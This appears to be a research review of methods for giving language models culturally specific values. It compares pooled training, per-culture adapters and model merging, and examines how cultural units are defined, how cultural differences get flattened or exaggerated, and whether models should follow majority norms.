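Much of the belief that pooling harms cultural models goes back to CultureLLM. Li, Sitaram and colleagues took 50 World Values Survey questions and had GPT-4 rephrase them and replace words with synonyms, while keeping each culture's answer fixed. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, at about six dollars per model, and also trained one unified model on all nine sets, using a system prompt that identified each example's culture. On 59 datasets, mostly for detecting offensive or hateful language, the separate models beat plain GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent and the unified model by just over 4 per cent. The researchers suggested that data from different cultures could "intertwine".

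Repetition is another possible explanation. For a single culture, performance improved with up to 500 added generated examples and fell with 1,000, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The unified model saw rewordings of the same 50 questions for all nine cultures, so both repetition and conflicting answers may have hurt it. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rewording method to Llama and Qwen, pooling helped on average, which also weakens the original finding.

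*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) cites the risk of cultural conflict as a reason to train separate models, but its main experiments include no pooled model for comparison. Its contribution is a way to produce training data, in which GPT-3.5 plays both Lily, who comes from an English-speaking culture, and a delegate from another culture, such as Abdul, who is Arab. The two discuss a question from the World Values Survey or a Pew survey, such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The prompt includes the survey answer from the delegate's culture, because without it Abdul's opinions could contradict those of Arab respondents.

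GPT-4 then extracts the delegate's opinions from the conversation. A checking step removes those that are irrelevant or contradict the survey, and a clustering step keeps one example from each group of near-duplicates. From 4,100 survey questions and answers, this produced 41,000 examples for fine-tuning eight models. The agents are used only to create this training data, so they add no computation when someone uses a finished model. The Arabic model, for example, answers in one generation, without any debate.

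Fine-tuning on the extracted opinions raised GPT-3.5's average F1 on Arabic moderation tasks from 0.370 to 0.451, and the checking and clustering steps raised it to 0.514. For Portuguese, the whole process raised the score only from 0.593 to 0.603. In Chinese, Korean and Turkish, the conversations made better training data than lists of ten reasons written by GPT-4. This supports using agents to generate varied data, but it does not show whether the eight datasets should be kept separate.

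Xu, Leng and colleagues did make that comparison with their system, CultureSPA, which uses even less outside data. Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 new questions modelled on the World Values Survey, then answered each one with and without a country in the prompt. The researchers kept an answer only if naming the country changed it, assuming that these answers are the most typical of the culture. This left 62,127 examples for 18 countries. They trained separate and joint models on different shares of the data and scored them against each country's most common survey answers, with 100 as a perfect match.

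| Share of data used | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 66.19 | 65.75 | 66.23 | 66.44 | 66.75 |
| Joint model | 65.52 | 66.47 | 66.56 | 66.63 | 67.29 |

The joint model scored higher than the separate models at every data size except the smallest. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on many cultures together helps a model learn how they relate to one another. The differences are tiny, though. The untrained model scored 66.22 with the country in its prompt, so even the best result is only about one point higher. The separate models' score fell by 0.44 when their data doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, which suggests that changes of half a point may be noise.

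The joint model lost at 20 per cent of the data, where it should have had its largest lead if sharing data mainly helped when examples were scarce. But that condition made every country's dataset small. The argument for sharing is about pooling a country that has little data with several that have a lot, which this experiment did not test.

CultureSPA's data also suits pooling unusually well. All the answers come from what one model had already learned about the 18 countries. Much of the training may therefore teach a general skill, using the country given in the prompt, that is the same for every country. Real respondents' answers might conflict more.

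### Mixing data or merging models

Merging is a compromise in which developers train separate models but deliver only one. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merging with joint training for multilingual safety. They started from Aya 23, an open model with eight billion weights, and fine-tuned a copy for each of six languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Russian. The training data for each copy was a mix of general instructions and safe replies to harmful requests. They merged the six copies with TIES, which resolves conflicts over the direction of each weight's change, and compared the result with one model trained on all six languages' data. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

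The merged model did better on both measures, with up to 6.6 per cent less harmful output and a 3.8 per cent improvement on general tasks. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better still, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general tasks. Aakanksha and colleagues read this as evidence of interference between languages. If so, merging only moves the interference from training to the point when the weights are combined.

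A related experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt that merging beats pooled training in general. The researchers merged a model trained on safety data with one trained on general data, and compared the result with a model trained on a fixed mixture containing 15 per cent safety data. After preference training, the merged model that did best on safety cut harmful output by 65.1 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for the mixture. But a model trained only on safety data cut it by 68.2 per cent and also beat the mixture on general tasks, so the mixture was a weak baseline. The researchers also tried only three mixtures of data, while they searched over several merging weights.

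The merging method also matters. Compared with the mixture, TIES improved safety by 10.4 points after preference training but worsened it by 11.4 points after supervised fine-tuning. Joint training also beat TIES in Yadav and colleagues' own tests.

The goal in the safety test is nearly the same for all six languages, since a reply that helps someone build a bomb is harmful in both Hindi and French. Merging is harder for cultural values, because two experts may give conflicting answers about obedience to parents, and the merged model must then choose between them from the prompt alone. Joint training at least gives a model practice in using the prompt this way.

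### What each option costs

Training time and storage rarely decide the choice between one pooled model and an adapter per culture. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained their Bielik adapter in 13.6 minutes on one graphics processor. An adapter of the size used in CoCoA adds about 13.6 million weights to Llama 3.1 8B, or roughly 27 megabytes at two bytes per weight, while the model itself takes up about 16 gigabytes. A hundred such adapters would take up less than a fifth as much space as the base model. Testing each adapter and collecting the user information required for routing are larger burdens.

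On present evidence, a pooled adapter that receives the user's country or language is a sensible starting point, and a separate adapter is justified only if it outperforms the pooled one on the culture it serves. Separate adapters make most sense when a service already knows which population it is for, as a national health service would, because the service then needs no router. A developer could also pool only populations that give similar answers, but the best grouping could change from topic to topic. Slovaks, for example, resemble Americans on the importance of God but may not on other questions.

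| Cost | One pooled adapter | One adapter per culture, with a router | Separate models merged into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run on all the data, with one group of settings for every culture | One short run per culture, each with its own settings to tune | One run per culture, then a search for good merging weights |
| Storage | The base model and one adapter | The base model and one small adapter per culture | One model of the original size, plus the separate versions if the developer wants to merge again |
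| Routing errors | None, but the model can still misjudge the culture from the prompt | A wrong choice loses the benefit and can make answers worse than the base model's | None, but every user gets the same blend |
| Adding a culture | Retrain on the enlarged data and retest every culture | Train one adapter, add it to the router's list and retest the router | Train one model, merge again and retest every culture |

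## Whose values a cultural expert stands for

A pooled model and a set of separate adapters both need training data labelled by culture, so somebody has to decide before training which people count as one culture. Most developers use countries. In the survey answers on the importance of God described earlier, Americans averaged 6.7 out of 10, but 39 per cent chose 10, so the rest averaged about 4.6. An expert that answers 7 for "Americans" is close to the national average, but it describes neither the most devout nor the rest.

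The table shows what other groupings would do with this division.

| Unit | Effect on the division over God | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | It disappears into an average that also covers Canada and Brazil | Societies on one continent can differ widely |
| Country | An average hides it, but the full distribution of answers would show it | The largest groups dominate |
| Value cluster | Devout Americans may end up with devout Nigerians | People who agree about God may disagree about freedom or work |
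| Community, such as a congregation | It appears as a difference between communities | Communities overlap, and many have little data |
| Individual | Nothing is averaged | The system has to learn each user's views, which do not reveal what other people expect |

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, argue for representing the values of communities rather than individuals. They argue that learning each person's values takes a lot of resources, and that the right way to behave in a social situation also depends on shared expectations. But the four communities in their dataset are China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so in practice they still start from countries.

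Smaller groups give noisier estimates. If a religious minority makes up 15 per cent of a country, a survey of 1,200 people would include about 180 of its members, but a sample of 100 people would include only 15. Wu and Bodhwani warn that very fine divisions can make this noise look like real differences between groups. Overlapping groups also can't simply be weighted and added up, because someone who is both young and Muslim would count twice.

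Choosing the right unit does not guarantee that an expert represents it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticises weighting community models by population share because the method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

### How much people in one country differ

Yao and colleagues compared groups by age, gender, region and ethnicity, using a questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as tradition and self-direction. On average, groups within a culture differed by 0.306, and cultures differed by 0.354. Small groups differ partly by chance, but chance can't explain all of the difference within cultures, because demographic groups were further from their community's full sample than random subsets were.

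The comparison would probably look different with other countries, because China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian history that may make the gap between their cultures unusually small. As described earlier, a simple classifier could usually identify which of five very different countries a respondent came from, using the survey answers behind PLURAL. The two results are compatible, because countries can differ little on any one value and still have recognisable patterns across dozens of questions.

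People may also see more disagreement at home than abroad. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about situations where a custom conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a guest at an Indian dinner might want to start while the food is hot, although custom is to wait for the host. Participants agreed least when the situation was set in their own country. Psychologists have long found that people see their own group as more varied than other groups, so this result may partly reflect how people judge unfamiliar cultures. The result is still a reason not to let outsiders, or models trained on outsiders' descriptions, decide how strict a custom is.

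The six models in the main test were more likely to let personal preference override custom in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Part of this pattern could be accurate, since some societies enforce norms more strictly than others. But a model that treats Americans as individuals and Indians as followers of custom also repeats a familiar stereotype.

### Flattening and caricature

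A model can misrepresent the differences between countries in two ways. It can flatten them, so that everyone sounds alike, or exaggerate them into caricature. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, proposed a measure that distinguishes the two. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions to get a midpoint. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with base-2 logarithms, between each country's distribution and the midpoint. The average over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence (CD). The final score (CDP) divides the model's cultural divergence by that of real people:

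$$\text{CDP}=\frac{\text{CD}_{\text{model}}}{\text{CD}_{\text{people}}}$$

A CDP below 100 per cent means flattening, and one above 100 per cent means caricature. Suppose one country splits 60–40 on a question and another splits 40–60. A model that always gives each country's majority answer turns these splits into 100–0 and 0–100. The divergence rises from 0.007 to 0.311, more than 40 times the human level, although the model gets the majority right for both countries.

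Chae and colleagues had four open models answer the World Values Survey and a personality test, with 300 simulated respondents per country. When the prompt gave only the respondent's country, the differences between countries were 184 to 501 per cent of those among human respondents. Detailed personas, with attributes such as beliefs and lifestyle, reduced them to 14 to 59 per cent. The researchers drew those attributes from the same list for every country, which probably caused some of the reduction.

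The detailed personas flattened the differences between countries the most, yet they usually had the best scores on the standard distance measures. To see how this could happen, Chae and colleagues gave every country the same distribution, the average of the human ones. This erased all national differences, but on the World Values Survey questions its error was only 9.3 per cent of the typical model's. Jensen–Shannon scores, which much of the evidence for cultural systems relies on, therefore depend little on whether a model tells countries apart. CDP is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy, because a model that swapped Kenya's answers with Germany's would still score 100 per cent.

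Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers differ less between countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on survey answers from 14 countries and then had them answer as individual respondents. Agreement with the real respondents rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity, which measures how much answers differ between people from different countries, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. The human figure was 37.9.

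The tuned models often gave everyone the same answer. People chose 3.61 different options per question on average, while the tuned models chose between 1.06 and 1.71. When asked about trusting people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "not very much". The researchers suggest that this answer covers the opinions on either side of it. But under their scoring, which gives partial credit for near misses, always answering "somewhat" would have earned about five points more. The training set came from only 20 people per country, chosen to give varied answers, so it may not have reflected how common each answer was. For one Nigerian persona, training reduced a Qwen model's agreement from 51.5 to 37.6.

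Those models were trained on pooled data. Agarwal and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each country on PLURAL, using DPO, but the models kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Supervised fine-tuning kept 30 per cent. Interference between countries can't explain this loss, because no model saw another country's data.

### Four kinds of cultural error

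In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) sorted cultural mistakes into four types and counted them in seven systems' answers to questions about culture. The table shows the percentage of answers with each type of mistake for CulturePark, which had the lowest rates, for an ordinary open model, and for whichever system did worst.

| Error | Meaning | CulturePark | Qwen3-8B | Worst system |
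|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Overgeneralised claims about a culture | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Homogenisation | Treating a varied culture as uniform | 15.8 | 23.5 | 26.4 |
| Over-sanitisation | Refusing, or being too vague to be useful | 12.6 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Context collapse | Applying a norm in the wrong setting | 11.7 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| At least one error | | 36.4 | 54.9 | 57.9 |

Homogenisation was the most common error in every system. The paper's headline 18 per cent reduction in failures is a difference of 18.5 percentage points between Qwen and CulturePark, or a relative reduction of about a third.

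The exact rates deserve little weight. Language models wrote the reference answers and did the automated judging, and nobody from the cultures concerned checked for stereotypes. More than half of the 1,500 prompts fall into two categories about festivals, so the test is weak evidence about contested values. If the researchers used only the dataset's test portion, the rates come from 150 prompts. CulturePark's lead over CultureLLM, which made at least one error in 41.2 per cent of answers, could then easily be due to chance.

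### Asking people instead of models

Three newer datasets rely more on people than on a model's description of them. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from an existing survey. Yao and colleagues recruited their own participants for Re³Culture. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, which records which replies people prefer.

| Dataset | Who was asked | What they provided | Main finding |
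|---|---|---|---|
| PLURAL (July 2026) | 156,658 survey respondents in 92 countries, of whom the first release covers 2,000 in 20 | Survey answers, which language models turned into dilemmas and replies | Training cut the error on a separate cultural profile by 15.7 to 27.7 per cent in five countries |
| Re³Culture (October 2026) | More than 700 people in four Asian countries | Questionnaires, rules of conduct, and ranked values with written answers for over 6,000 situated questions | General values barely predict priorities in a specific situation |
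| Community Alignment (2025) | About 3,500 people in five countries | Choices between replies, in several languages | Replies from 21 models varied less than the preferences of 15,000 people |

PLURAL gives the most direct evidence that training on real survey answers helps. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model for India on PLURAL and another on the same amount of data from invented personas. PLURAL reduced the error by 18.1 per cent, and the persona data reduced it by 7.0 per cent. People in India and Japan judged the PLURAL model's replies more typical of their country than the original model's in 72 and 71 per cent of comparisons, respectively. In Brazil the figure was 58 per cent, which was not clearly better than chance. The researchers had picked the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary conversations.

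Re³Culture is closer to people's own words. Each participant chose a realistic situation, ranked the values at stake and wrote an answer, once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected. Yao and colleagues then tried to use each participant's general questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

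Participants had to choose situations they considered culturally distinctive, and the researchers had already used language models to filter out questions without cultural differences. The dataset is therefore good for studying those differences but probably exaggerates how often they matter in ordinary conversation.

Another weakness of training on people's choices between replies, as in Community Alignment, is that a model may learn more about what a good answer looks like than about what a community believes. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for their choices in PRISM, a similar dataset, in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Just 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness.

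Replacing the participants with models would bring back the original problem. Yao and colleagues found that simulated people in nearly every culture matched adults under 45 better than older ones. In Singapore, the simulated people matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

### Should a model follow the majority?

Better data can show what a community's members believe, but not whether a model should act on those beliefs. The practical case for following local norms is that good advice depends on what other people expect. Borah and colleagues give the example of someone who values honesty, works where people expect indirect feedback, and asks whether to correct a coworker in public. Advice that ignores that expectation could damage the person's standing at work. Yao and colleagues likewise argue that individual preferences alone can't settle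 how to behave in a social situation.

There is also an argument about power. A model that doesn't follow local norms follows somebody else's, usually its developer's. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's criticism that a narrow demographic group shapes AI safety and lacks the legitimacy to do so. On this view, a model that gives everyone the same individualist advice imposes a culture rather than staying neutral.

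A model can know a norm without endorsing it. It can tell the honest employee how colleagues will probably react and leave the decision to the employee. "The community's norms" also usually means the majority's norms, even though the people they restrict belong to the community too.

In Agarwal and colleagues' dataset, when a survey respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, the system wrote replies defending that position. If a woman asked a model trained on such replies about returning to work, it could present her neighbours' prejudice as personal advice. The researchers ask whether this would represent people faithfully or reproduce harmful bias, and leave the question open. Borah and colleagues warn that models which give too much weight to norms can reinforce conformity and social pressure.

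Defenders of local norms can answer that somebody has to decide which views are harmful. If developers remove every view they consider illiberal, they may reintroduce a Western bias under the label of safety. Ali and colleagues draw on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that conflicting values can each be valid and that no single ranking of them is correct. They also cite Iason Gabriel's argument that the main challenge is to find a fair process for deciding whose values count.

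Berlin's point supports tolerance of different priorities, such as family over career, but it doesn't imply that a majority may decide what a minority is allowed to do. The rights-based objection is therefore strong when a model recommends limiting someone's freedom and weak when it explains table manners. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* takes a similar middle position. It treats the ability to represent many preferences as a useful step, but doesn't recommend steering models towards all of them.

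People can also be wrong about what their community believes. In Borah and colleagues' study, participants in Brazil and India put personal preference before custom more often when choosing for themselves than when judging what was socially appropriate. Participants in the United States and South Africa did so more often when judging what was appropriate, though the differences were modest overall. When people privately depart from a norm they think others support, a model that repeats the norm can make it look more popular than it is. Yao and colleagues found that the values of simulated people were usually closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. Asking evaluators which reply is "typical", as the PLURAL study did, rewards models for the same tendency.

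### Does including more people make a model less safe?

One result may reflect a conflict between representing a culture and keeping a model safe. Training on PLURAL brought models closer to the target countries on seven of nine cultural dimensions, but hardly changed their position on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may make models resist answers that favor less gender equality. They didn't test this, and the models' match with the target countries got worse on a dimension about kindness and generosity, where safety training is a less obvious explanation.

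Ali and colleagues measured the relationship more directly. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, and raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

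| Handling of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's judgement | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than a majority vote did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. Part of the gain may come from more training data, since training only on unanimous cases uses a small fraction of the replies. But averaging the ratings into one score per reply did almost as well as keeping them all, so the benefit seems to come from using everyone's judgement rather than from keeping differing ratings separate.

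Who gave the ratings also mattered. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic replies than models trained on men's (a difference of 0.035). Giving one group more influence can therefore make a model slightly more or less safe by this measure. The study covered two wealthy Western countries and didn't test a case where most people support restricting a minority's rights, so it can't settle the dispute over majority values.

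### Systems that need to know who is asking

CuMA's router and OG-MAR's search for similar respondents both use a personal profile, which a chatbot usually lacks. A system could ask the user for one, guess one or work without one.

Guessing which community a user belongs to is hard. To decide whether someone belonged to a community, Yao and colleagues considered nationality, ethnicity, where the person lived and for how long, main language, family background and the person's own sense of identity. A chatbot may know only the user's language and approximate location. Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it assigns to a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of users belong to a minority religion and a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time for members and non-members alike. Among 1,000 users, it correctly identifies 45 of the 50 members but also wrongly labels 95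 others as members. About two-thirds of the people who receive the minority's version of an answer therefore don't belong to the minority.

Asking users avoids some wrong guesses but creates a privacy risk. European data protection law gives special protection to information about religion and ethnic origin. A stored profile could expose someone who has left a religion in a place where that is dangerous, and an inferred profile could do the same even if the person never disclosed anything. Users who decline to answer also need a version that works well, so that they don't have to give up privacy to get good responses.

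The benefit of a profile is also uncertain. When Borah and colleagues told models a participant's country, age and gender, two of the models came closer to matching how often people put preference before custom, but DeepSeek's average error rose from 0.092 to 0.128. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and check a reference population, not to assume what an individual member thinks.

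For many questions, knowing the situation is more useful than knowing the user's identity. In Borah and colleagues' study, the country where a scenario took place predicted people's answers better than the country they came from. Someone asking whether to bring wine to a dinner in Jakarta can name the city and the hosts' customs without revealing their own religion. When a question is about the user's own life, a system can ask what matters to them and use the answer only in that conversation.
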